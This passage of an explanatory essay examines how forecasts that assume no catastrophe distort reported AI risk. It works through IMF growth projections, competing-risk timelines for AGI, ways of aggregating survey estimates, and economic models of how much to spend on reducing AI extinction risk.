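# How excluding tail scenarios from baseline forecasts distorts reported AI risk

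## What a baseline forecast is and what it leaves out

A baseline forecast is the central projection that a forecaster publishes, usually on the assumption, stated or not, that nothing extreme happens. Governments, central banks, companies and research groups all produce them. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often work the same way. An economist may project how much AI will add to growth, or a researcher may name the year by which machines will match people at most work, with both leaving out war, catastrophe and any sudden leap in AI capabilities. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but the result is conditional on those events not happening, and that condition is easily lost when someone else quotes the number. Losing it matters more than usual for AI, because much of the worry about AI concerns the outcomes that a baseline leaves out.

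An ordinary economic forecast shows how a baseline can leave out a known risk. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) that the global economy would grow by 3.3% that year. IMF staff assumed that the trade policies in place at the end of December would be permanent and that energy prices would fall by about 7%. Among the risks listed a few pages later, they wrote that an escalation of geopolitical tensions, "particularly in the Middle East or Ukraine", could disrupt shipping routes and drive up commodity prices, but they did not include that possibility in the 3.3% forecast.

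On the day of publication, Wiseman (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *IMF upgrades outlook for suprisingly reslient world economy to 3.3% growth*, that the IMF "expects that global growth will come in at 3.3% this year". He quoted IMF economists on "heightened uncertainty" but did not mention a possible war or the assumption about energy prices.

War broke out in the Middle East at the end of February. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) for April replaced the usual baseline with a "reference forecast" of 3.1% growth, which assumed a short war whose disruptions would fade by the middle of the year. It also included an adverse scenario with growth of 2.5% and a severe one with about 2%. IMF staff calculated that without the war they would have raised the January forecast slightly, to 3.4%, and rightly pointed out that earlier editions had often flagged this risk. The January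 forecast was therefore doing well under its own assumptions, but the version that reached newspaper readers gave them no way of knowing that it depended on those assumptions.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The 3.3% was a conditional forecast, which describes what happens if some stated condition holds. An unconditional, or all-things-considered, forecast counts every possibility at its probability. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how central banks handle risk, expresses the difference in symbols. If $y$ is the outcome, such as next year's growth, the baseline is $p(y \mid A_0, M_0)$, the probabilities of the different values of $y$ given a set of assumptions $A_0$ describing "normal" conditions and a model $M_0$ of the economy. The unconditional forecast is $p(y)$, which isn't conditioned on either.

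Both expressions stand for a predictive distribution, the full set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Forecasters usually publish a single number taken from it, and there is more than one way to take it. Suppose a forecaster believes the following about growth next year (the figures are invented):

| Kind of year | Growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4% | 35% |
| Ordinary | 3% | 30% |
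| Weak | 2% | 25% |
| Severe crisis | −6% | 10% |

The mode, the most likely value, is 4%. The median, which has half the probability on each side, is 3%, because the halfway point counting up from the worst outcome falls in the "ordinary" row. The mean is the probability-weighted average, (0.35 × 4) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.10 × −6), or 2.2%. All three are valid summaries of the same beliefs. They differ because the distribution is skewed, with the worst outcome much further from the middle than the best one. If the crisis shrank the economy by 20% instead of 6%, the mean would fall to 0.8%, but the mode and median would not change.

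The crisis row is a tail scenario, meaning an outcome, good or bad, that the forecaster judges unlikely and that lies far from the baseline. A forecaster who assumes there will be no crisis and averages the other three rows gets 3.1%. This is a correct conditional forecast, but it is almost a percentage point above the unconditional mean. No number in the table is both the most likely outcome and a guide to what matters for a decision, though Adrian and colleagues add that people often want a single number to be both.

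### Four kinds of omission

Forecasts about AI can leave out four different things, and the omissions do not all push in the same direction.

One excluded scenario is a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity. Surveys on the subject set the threshold at more than 10% of people within five years. An AI system might escape human control, or people might use one to build a biological weapon. A projection of wages in 2040 that rules out both applies only to worlds in which AI goes tolerably well. Such a projection is legitimate, but it doesn't help a reader judge how likely those worlds are.

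A forecast can also leave out catastrophes not caused by AI, such as a nuclear war or a natural pandemic. These matter to AI forecasts too, because forecasters who predict when human-level AI will arrive usually assume, without saying so, that chip factories will still be running.

Discontinuities, meaning sudden breaks from trend in AI capability or economic growth, need separate treatment because they may be beneficial and need not cause deaths. In January the IMF kept two AI scenarios out of its baseline forecast. Faster adoption might add as much as 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026, while a moderate fall in AI share prices, as part of a general tightening of financial conditions, would subtract 0.4 points. Both effects are small, and neither resembles the jump that some AI researchers discuss, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI and progress becomes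 several times faster. A forecaster can therefore publish a list of risks alongside the baseline and still omit tail scenarios. Adrian and colleagues observe that the scenarios central banks use for monetary policy typically cover large risks but not extreme ones.

The remaining omission is society's response to the danger. A business-as-usual scenario assumes that current practice continues with no new response, which can make a risk look bigger than it is. The same war, for example, closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF estimated in October that the closure would have cut world growth this year by 0.9 percentage points if supply had not adjusted. But Gulf exporters rerouted some of their output, producers elsewhere pumped more, and buyers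 ran down their stocks. These responses, along with a world economy that needs less oil than it used to, reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, so a forecast that ignored the response would have put the loss about three times as high.

Xinhua also reports that the IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by double digits, which hardly affects the world average. Running down stocks works only for a while, and the IMF warned that inventories were approaching levels at which prices could jump.

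Responses can also backfire. In the 1960s the American Academy of Arts and Sciences convened a Commission on the Year 2000, and its journal printed the discussions as *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). One member, Fred Iklé, spoke there of the self-defeating prophecy, as when someone predicts a population explosion and works to prevent it. He then gave a case of the reverse. Washington had launched its Atoms for Peace programme in 1953 out of concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, and in his view the programme had helped Israel towards them. (Another member, Harold Orlans, doubted that anything could have held proliferation back by more than a year or two.)

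A forecast that leaves out catastrophes or sudden jumps tends to hide extreme outcomes, while one that leaves out any response to the danger can exaggerate it. A forecaster who leaves out both has no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

### Where the practice comes from

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made forecasting without surprises a deliberate method. They extended long-running trends into "surprise-free" projections, combined these into a "standard world", and then worked out "canonical variations" on it. The Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded in 1961, kept the method. Its later paper *Hudson Standard World #1* offered a "surprise-free, largely business-as-usual projection" for 1975 to 2000 as the first of ten alternatives, and included a chapter on important surprises and turning points.

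Kahn had considered the risk of nuclear war. The speaker who introduced his *The Year 2000*, a recorded public talk, credited him with the point that odds of 1 in 50 (presumably each year) add up to about an even chance of nuclear war by the end of the century. Kahn left such a war out of the standard world as a choice of method, so readers could not infer from the omission how likely he thought it was.

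Kahn and Wiener wrote that *The Year 2000* was not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future", but readers took it as prediction. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, quotes this disclaimer but argues that the book contains hundreds of statements most naturally read as predictions. The reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *Toward the Year 2000* also referred to "the authors' predictions", including one that East Germany would still exist and be more legitimate than ever.

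Kahn and Wiener were partly to blame for this. They also listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by 2000, and said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the 100 forecasts accurate, and Muehlhauser concludes that the two men were hugely overconfident. Those were forecasts of inventions, so the score doesn't measure how well surprise-free projections perform, but it does suggest that Kahn and Wiener moved between speculating and predicting without always saying so.

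Official forecasters developed a similar idea for practical reasons. Finance ministries, for example, need a revenue projection before they can write a budget. Before each policy meeting, staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare a baseline, which is a judgmental projection under set assumptions. Since the mid-1990s, they have routinely presented alternative scenarios alongside it.

### Why forecasters use baselines

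The case for a single-path forecast is easiest to see in budgeting. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had served in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described how the Democratic Party drew up its election platforms. In 1960 the drafters produced "merely a list of ideas" and dismissed questions about cost. In 1964 they worked from projections of national output, federal revenue and the growth of existing programmes, which left about $5.5 billion a year to spend. Moynihan thought this made the platform serious. A range of possible revenues would have better reflected what anyone knew, but someone would still have had to choose a figure from it before promising anything.

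Fixed conditions also make forecasts comparable. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) for October assumes that governments keep to their established policies, most exchange rates stay at their recent average in real terms, and oil averages $95.74 a barrel in 2026. Some of these would be odd as beliefs about the future, but as conventions they let readers see what has changed since the previous edition. Fixed conditions also help isolate causes. The April estimate of the war's effect on the growth forecast is the difference between two conditional forecasts, 3.4% and 3.1%. It could not have been calculated from an all-things-considered forecast that already included some chance of war.

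Modelling tools also limit what a baseline can capture. Adrian and colleagues explain that the large models behind central-bank baselines approximate the economy around a normal state, usually hold the typical size of shocks fixed, and only partly represent bank runs and fire sales. Modellers can produce a deep recession by putting a big enough shock into such a model, but inflation and interest rates may then move together in ways that make no sense. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve's staff projected 2008 growth of 1.3% in their baseline and −0.4% in their "credit crunch" scenario, the worst they ran for the domestic economy. The Great Recession was later officially dated as starting that same month.

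This is a good reason not to push a baseline model into the tail, but a weaker reason for having no view of the tail. By Adrian and colleagues' conversion of their figures, staff at the New York Fed, who were in daily contact with the money markets, gave a 25% chance that the economy would shrink over the year. Professional forecasters outside the Fed gave 7%. The staff's judgment reflected a risk that the standard model did not. Judgment won't always do that, and formal estimates of the tails have failed too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Reserve's staff suspended one of their own risk exhibits because they thought its distributions were unreliable.

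Giving weight to extreme scenarios can also make a forecast worse. Moynihan recalled that in 1961, when unemployment was high, many people feared that automation would wipe out jobs wholesale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics saw no sign of this in its productivity figures, and in the end, he said, its people "knew more about it than did the alarmists". A forecaster who had given the alarmists' scenario a lot of weight would have done worse than one who stayed with the trend.

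The most general defence is that a forecast misleads nobody if it states its assumptions. The IMF's October volume lists its assumptions before its forecasts and assesses the risks around the baseline in a separate box. Journalists can report the assumptions too. In April, Axios' *Iran war "halted" global economic momentum and fueled inflation, IMF warns* (2026) told readers that the projections assumed a relatively short conflict, and it gave the figures for both of the worse scenarios. This defence fully answers the charge of deception, but only for readers who see the assumptions.

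Many people overlook the conditions attached to a forecast. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Roger Revelle recalled an official 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The man in charge of the forecast had said it would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. "Everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider," Revelle said; by 1965 the population was already 190 million. Other reports include the conditions but place them far from the forecast. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News in October as *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), gives the 3.1% forecast in its first sentence. The conditions that oil and gas shipments through Hormuz resume by March and that the boom in AI demand moderates appear more than a dozen paragraphs later.

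Whether a baseline forecast misleads therefore depends heavily on what happens to its condition after publication, which is an empirical question. For AI forecasts, we need to know where the condition gets lost between the forecaster's list of assumptions and the person who acts on the number, and what that person then gets wrong.

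## How the assumption changes the number

A reader who takes a baseline for an unconditional forecast makes an error whose size follows from basic probability theory. Let $X$ be the quantity of interest, such as world output in 2050, and let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe before then. The law of total expectation splits the mean of $X$ into two parts:

$$E[X] = (1-p)\,E[X \mid \text{no catastrophe}] + p\,E[X \mid \text{catastrophe}]$$

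Someone who publishes a baseline reports $E[X \mid \text{no catastrophe}]$ and drops both $p$ and $E[X \mid \text{catastrophe}]$. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the baseline and the true mean:

$$E[X \mid \text{no catastrophe}] - E[X] = p\,\big(E[X \mid \text{no catastrophe}] - E[X \mid \text{catastrophe}]\big)$$

The gap is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by how much worse things are if it happens. For the invented growth table above, that is 10% of 9.1 points, or about 0.9 points. A reader who sees only the baseline can't calculate the gap, because the baseline includes neither factor.

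The formula is exact, but for AI nobody knows $p$. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risks, so experts often rely on their best guesses. The formula is therefore more useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on $p$ than for producing a corrected forecast.

The median doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe is, as the growth table showed, but it does depend on its probability, $p$. If every catastrophic outcome is worse than every ordinary one, the unconditional median is the point in the baseline distribution with a share $(0.5-p)/(1-p)$ of outcomes below it. When $p$ is 10%, that is the 44th percentile instead of the 50th. A forecaster can therefore include a catastrophe honestly and still publish a median that has hardly changed.

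All of this requires $X$ to have a value after the catastrophe. Output has one, even if it is zero. But if $X$ is the date on which AI matches human abilities, and a nuclear war ends AI research for good, then $X$ has no value and "assuming no catastrophe" can mean more than one thing.

### Three answers to one question

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant described the problem in a 2018 post, *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*. People often ask for the date by which there is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, "conditioned on" civilisation not collapsing for another reason first. Garrabrant imagines a forecaster, Alice, who would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if she ignored every other danger. She would also think an extinction-level nuclear war equally likely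 at any time in that period if AGI were impossible. The two dates are independent, but whichever event happens first prevents the other.

If war is simply taken out of Alice's model, her median date for AGI is 50 years from now.

Her plain, unconditional probability of AGI by year $t$ takes a little more work. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, give medical researchers a recipe for this kind of problem. For each short interval, they multiply the chance that neither event has happened yet by the chance that the event of interest happens now, and then they add up the products. For Alice, the chance that neither event has happened by year $t$ is $(1-t/100)^2$. If neither has, the chance of AGI in the next year is about $1/(100-t)$. The product is $\frac{1}{100}(1-t/100)$, and adding this up from year 0 to year $t$ gives

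$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) = \frac{t}{100} - \frac{t^2}{20{,}000}$$

The probability that AGI has arrived without a war coming first is 37.5% at year 50 and reaches 50% only at year 100. It can't go higher, because war is just as likely as AGI to come first.

Taken literally, the question is conditional on AGI coming first. That has a probability of one half, so conditioning on it doubles the formula above, to $1-(1-t/100)^2$. This equals 50% when $t = 100(1-1/\sqrt{2})$, or about 29 years. Garrabrant gives Alice's median as 33 years, but that is the mean of the conditional distribution (100/3). The error doesn't weaken the argument, since the correct median is even further from 50.

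| | War removed from the model | Given that AGI comes first | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by year 25 | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| AGI by year 50 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| AGI by year 75 | 75% | 94% | 47% |
| AGI by year 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Median date | 50 years | 29 years | 100 years, and only just |

Excluding futures in which war comes before AGI makes the forecast AGI date earlier, because most of the futures removed are ones with late AGI dates. The later AGI would arrive, the more time there is for war to happen first. War comes first 90% of the time if AGI would have arrived in year 90, but only 10% of the time if it would have arrived in year 10.

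Garrabrant thinks most people who hear the question imagine the other catastrophes magically gone, and that this version is more useful to discuss. But some people take the words literally, so a survey that uses the phrase without explaining it may collect answers to two different questions. Alice's answers to those two questions are 21 years apart.

### Competing risks

Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem as one of competing risks, where whichever event happens first prevents or changes the others. For example, a man who dies of heart disease cannot later die of prostate cancer. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard terms. The net risk is the risk of an event if the competing event were eliminated, and the crude risk is the risk with the competing event left in place.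 Alice's 50 years comes from a net risk, and her plain probability is a crude risk. The 29 years comes from a crude risk scaled up until it reaches 100%, which is neither a net risk nor a crude risk.

Garrabrant also proposes a procedure for getting the 50-year answer from someone whose model includes war. Suppose Alice imagines four equally likely futures, with AGI in year 20, war in year 40, AGI in year 60 and AGI in year 80. Conditioning on no war removes the war future and gives the other three a third each, so the chance of AGI by year 20 rises from 25% to 33%. Under Garrabrant's procedure, Alice instead replaces the war with a fresh draw from the futures in which nothing had happened before year 40. The war's 25% then goes only to years 60 and 80, so the chance of AGI by year 20 stays at 25%.

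This closely resembles a well-known account of the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual way to estimate the time to an event when some subjects drop out of a study early. *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (Tichy, 2025) describes how Bradley Efron showed in 1967 that the method amounts to "redistribution to the right", meaning that it shares the probability attached to a subject who drops out among those still under observation at later times.

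Medical researchers often get the distinction wrong, even with real data. Satagopan and colleagues describe two patients with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. Neither had developed the cancer, but one was alive at 509 months and the other died at 522. A standard Kaplan–Meier analysis treats them alike, although only the first could still develop it. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) explains that researchers who use the method this way overestimate how many patients will get the disease. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of patients facing competing risks, all from leading medical journals, and found problems of this kind in 35. Forecasters working from intuition, with no data on past AGIs, seem unlikely to do better.

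An estimate made with the danger removed depends on how the danger is removed. Koller and colleagues borrow an illustration about survival in a "virtual world" without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy had prevented those deaths, the risk of dying from other causes would be unchanged, but if people had stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. Data on the actual patients cannot show which virtual world is the right one.

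One commenter on Garrabrant's post raises the equivalent problem for AGI. Military conflict makes nuclear war more likely, but it can also speed up computing, as it did with ENIAC, an early computer used for artillery tables and nuclear weapons calculations. A forecaster who excludes nuclear war has to decide whether to exclude military rivalry too, and AGI might arrive later without the rivalry. Another commenter confirms that Garrabrant's procedure gives 50 years for Alice, but doubts that it measures anything clear when AGI and war share causes. This is a serious weakness, because real forecasters presumably do think the causes overlap. It would be simpler to ask them what they would predict in a specified world without the war.

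The plain probability avoids this difficulty, but it mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about everything else. Koller and colleagues show the effect with an imaginary drug trial. At first, the disease kills patients at twice the rate of all other causes, so other causes eventually account for a third of the deaths. A drug then halves the death rate from the disease and does nothing else, but the share of deaths from other causes rises to half. Similarly, a forecaster's probability of nuclear war before AGI can rise just because they now expect AGI later. None of the three answers is best for every purpose, so forecasters have to say which one they are giving. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a recent commentary on clinical trials, says medical statisticians must do the same.

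### When a worse danger improves the forecast

Another comment on Garrabrant's post shows that a forecast can behave oddly when it excludes only the worst outcomes. The commenter imagines that the first human landing on another planet is 50 years away if all goes well, but that a setback such as an economic disaster or a pandemic could delay it. For illustration, suppose the setback has a 30% chance of happening. The mean date is then 53 years away if the delay would be 10 years, 65 if it would be 50 years, and 80 if it would be 100 years.

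If the setback is slightly worse again, it counts as a catastrophe. A forecaster who assumes no catastrophe then has to exclude those futures, so the mean date drops from 80 years back to 50, a 30-year improvement in the forecast even though the outlook is worse. As the commenter notes, a more realistic spread of setbacks would replace the jump with a curve that rises and later bends down, but the forecast would still improve at some point as the outlook got worse.

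Two forecasters with identical beliefs can publish different dates because they define "catastrophe" differently. A reader comparing the dates would mistake this difference in definitions for a disagreement about technology.

### When fast AI is also dangerous AI

Excluding Alice's war, which has nothing to do with AI, makes the AGI forecast earlier, but excluding catastrophes that AI itself causes can make it later. Suppose AI progress has a 20% chance of being fast and an 80% chance of being slow. Fast progress carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and slow progress a 1% risk (again, the figures are invented).

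Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 are fast, and 100 of those end in catastrophe. The other 800 are slow, and 8 of those do. Excluding the 108 catastrophes leaves 892 futures, of which 100 are fast. The share of fast futures has dropped from 20% to about 11%, although nobody has learned anything about how quickly AI will improve. In odds form, the odds of fast progress are multiplied by the ratio of the two survival chances:

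$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.50}{0.99} \approx 0.126$$

Odds of 0.126 to 1 are a probability of 11%. If fast and slow progress were equally dangerous, the ratio would be 1 and the share would stay at 20%. If slow progress were more dangerous, the effect would reverse. So the direction of the distortion depends on whether faster progress makes AI more dangerous, which people still dispute.

Excluding catastrophic futures also excludes some in which AI would otherwise have produced fast growth. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, the economy grows by 10% a year in fast futures and by 2% in slow ones. Growth averages 2.9% over the 892 surviving futures. If the forecaster instead assumes the danger is removed and keeps all 1,000 futures, growth averages 3.6%. Either number could be reported as "assuming no catastrophe", but 2.9% makes AI look less transformative than the forecaster believes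 it would be if it were safe.

### How an average can hide the tail

Publishing the unconditional mean corrects the bias, but the catastrophe can still be impossible to see in the forecast. Suppose an economist believes there is a 2% chance that a catastrophe will have destroyed half of the world's output by 2050. Including that chance lowers expected output in 2050 by 2% × 50%, or 1%. Spread over the 24 years from 2026, that is about 0.04 percentage points of growth a year. The IMF publishes its growth forecasts to one decimal place, so rounding would usually hide a correction of this size.

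Assuming greater damage doesn't change the forecast much. A 2% chance of losing all output, which would presumably mean nearly everybody had died, lowers expected output by 2% and yearly growth by about 0.08 points. The percentage fall in expected output can't exceed the probability of the catastrophe. Output per person can be even less informative. If a pandemic killed a tenth of the population and cut output by a tenth, output per person wouldn't change.

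A small, certain drag on the economy and a slight chance of ruin require very different preparations, but both can lower mean growth from a baseline of 3% to 2.96%. A reader who sees only the mean cannot tell which one it reflects.

### What a median of forecasters hides

Organisations that survey forecasters about AI risk usually have to reduce many probabilities to one, and their choice of summary also affects the reported risk. Suppose five out of nine forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other four put it at 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 14%. If the four worried forecasters raised their estimates to 90%, the median would still be 1%. This stability is useful when the outliers are careless or joking, but it discards information when they know something the others don't.

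*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, shows how widely the summaries can differ. The author took a 2021 model by Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps that all have to happen, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. Multiplying the six average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe if somebody built one.

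The author then treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about the true probabilities. They picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the picks together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%. A single low answer can bring a product that low. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to about 1%. About 5% of the products were 50% or higher. The median was a little under 3%, while the mean was 9.6%.

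For the headline figure, the author used a geometric mean of odds instead of either of these, and it came to 1.6%. Very low probabilities lower this mean sharply. Calculating it involves converting each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplying all $n$ odds together, taking the $n$th root and converting the result back to a probability.

The 1.6% is hard to defend as the probability of a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5%, which is already more than 1.6%. The correct way to combine risks across possible worlds is to take the simple mean. This follows from the law of total expectation again, with $X$ equal to 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Supporters of the geometric mean reply that it has been more accurate than the simple mean in tests on large sets of past forecasts.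 That is a fair argument for using it to pool several people's opinions on one question, but a much weaker one for using it to average over worlds, and the essay treats opinions as if they were worlds.

Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the mean either. When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, and multiplying the simple means of the six sets of answers gives 9.7%, almost exactly the simulation's result. The 18.7% figure was higher because the author had also used a geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each step. The essay is right that uncertainty drives the median far below the mean.

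The independence assumption is doubtful, however, as the author acknowledges. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and picking a different respondent for each step removes that correlation. If one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 95%, their overall risks are one in a million and 74%, with a mean of 37%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2%. The real survey answers were much less extreme, but when the author later kept each respondent's six answers together, the simple mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%.

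Steps can also overlap in what they describe. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a model with four layers of protection against AI, any one of which would be enough to save humanity. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But aligning an AI system, so that it wants what people want, is one way of keeping it under control. Once alignment has failed, that method is unavailable for human oversight, so the chance that oversight works should be below 50%. If that chance were 25%, the overall risk would be 9.4%.

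The survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* also had the problem Garrabrant described. The author forgot to say whether respondents should allow for other existential catastrophes. Some did, while others assumed the question meant "conditional on no other existential risk occurring". The author lists this as the survey's biggest omission and thinks it made the answers slightly too high on average.

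## When the missing tail changes a decision

Leaving a catastrophe out of a forecast does no practical harm if everyone who uses the forecast would make the same choice with it included. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI scheduling systems, and neither affects the chance of a catastrophe or how the hospital would fare in one. If the catastrophe has probability $p$, the expected advantage of the better system is $(1-p)$ times its advantage in ordinary futures. Since $(1-p)$ is never negative, the system that does better in the baseline is the right choice whatever $p$ is.

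Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a constant background risk of extinction works like an addition to the discount rate, the rate at which a planner marks down future benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 30 years away counts for about 41% of its full value. Adding a background risk of 0.5% a year lowers that to 35%. A long-lived investment that was barely worth making under the baseline forecast would no longer be worth it, but most choices would stay the same.

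The baseline fails when the choice affects the catastrophe itself. Suppose a safeguard on AI systems would cost 1% of output and halve a 5% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who assumes there will be no catastrophe sees only the cost. To count the tail, let $L$ be the share of output that a catastrophe would destroy over the same period. The expected loss is $0.05L$ without the safeguard and $0.01 + 0.025L$ with it, so the safeguard pays if

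$$0.025L > 0.01, \quad \text{or } L > 40\%$$

An economic projection that omits catastrophe can't register any benefit from the safeguard, however well it works.

The same calculation can also give the initial risk above which the safeguard is worthwhile. If a catastrophe would destroy all output, that threshold is 2%, so people who put the risk at 3% and people who put it at 30% should both adopt the safeguard.

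### Counting lives as well as output

Most people would give up more than a year's income to avoid being killed, so lost output is a poor measure of a catastrophe that kills them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies use to set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

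This changes the safeguard example. The safeguard would cost each American about $850 a year, or $8,500 over a decade. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting the risk from 5% to 2.5% is worth $250,000 per person. The safeguard would now break even at an initial risk of 0.17% instead of 2%.

Jones turns this reasoning into a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. In his baseline case, AI poses a one-off 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at 180 times annual consumption and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

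That is a lot of money for a third of a percentage point, and the best level of spending depends on the inputs. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers it to 8.3%. It falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises it to 29.5%.

Sometimes the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline case buys about three dollars' worth of reduced risk. With an initial risk of 0.1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, so it wouldn't be worth spending. Spending nothing is also best if the risk stays at 1% but spending is one-fifth as effective. Jones ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including initial risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs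 and zero in 33%.

These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the probability that spending is worthwhile. But they show that some spending is worthwhile across many combinations of inputs, and that the exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's spending model assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. Whether to build it is a harder question, because refusing also means giving up the benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines this trade-off with two models.

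In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. People should keep running it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. Jones puts the current value for an average American at 6, based on about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of annual consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so this value rises. They should stop running the AI when it reaches 10.

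How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how fast extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The best policy is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, the best policy is to stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best policy at either level of risk aversion is never to start.

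In his second model, Jones assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

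The results in the second column reflect a ceiling on wellbeing, which exists when risk aversion is above 1. At a risk aversion of 2, today's average American is at 6 on a scale capped at 7, by Jones's figures. Infinite wealth would add at most one point, so even with no other source of growth it would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth would also bring people close to the ceiling eventually, which halves the tolerable risk to 7.1%.

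The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a 29% risk. Jones's model can therefore favor either caution or risk-taking, depending on the benefits assumed. It leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, which he acknowledges could be better than going ahead at once. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though many would consider the first much worse.

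Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and get far more cautious answers. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over economic decisions and growth reaches 30%, unless the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. With their preferred settings, a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner acting for humanity should go ahead only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% at 2.

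Most of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner derive that value from consumption, measured as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. Their published limits follow if today's consumption is 47,000 times that minimum, which would fit an income of $47,000 a year and a survival minimum of one dollar. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. The last column of this table shows their limits recalculated with Jones's value.

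| Risk aversion | Years of consumption a year of life is worth, as published | Tolerable risk, as published | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Greater risk aversion still lowers the tolerable risk, but the model no longer implies that AI must be almost perfectly safe. Several prominent estimates of extinction risk from AI lie between 0.28% and 16%, so the choice of value could determine whether building it is worthwhile under the model.

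Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in that world grows by 30% a year and would make up the cut in about seven years. The result is also less sensitive to the value of life, and would be about 80% with Jones's value.

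### When the expected loss has no limit

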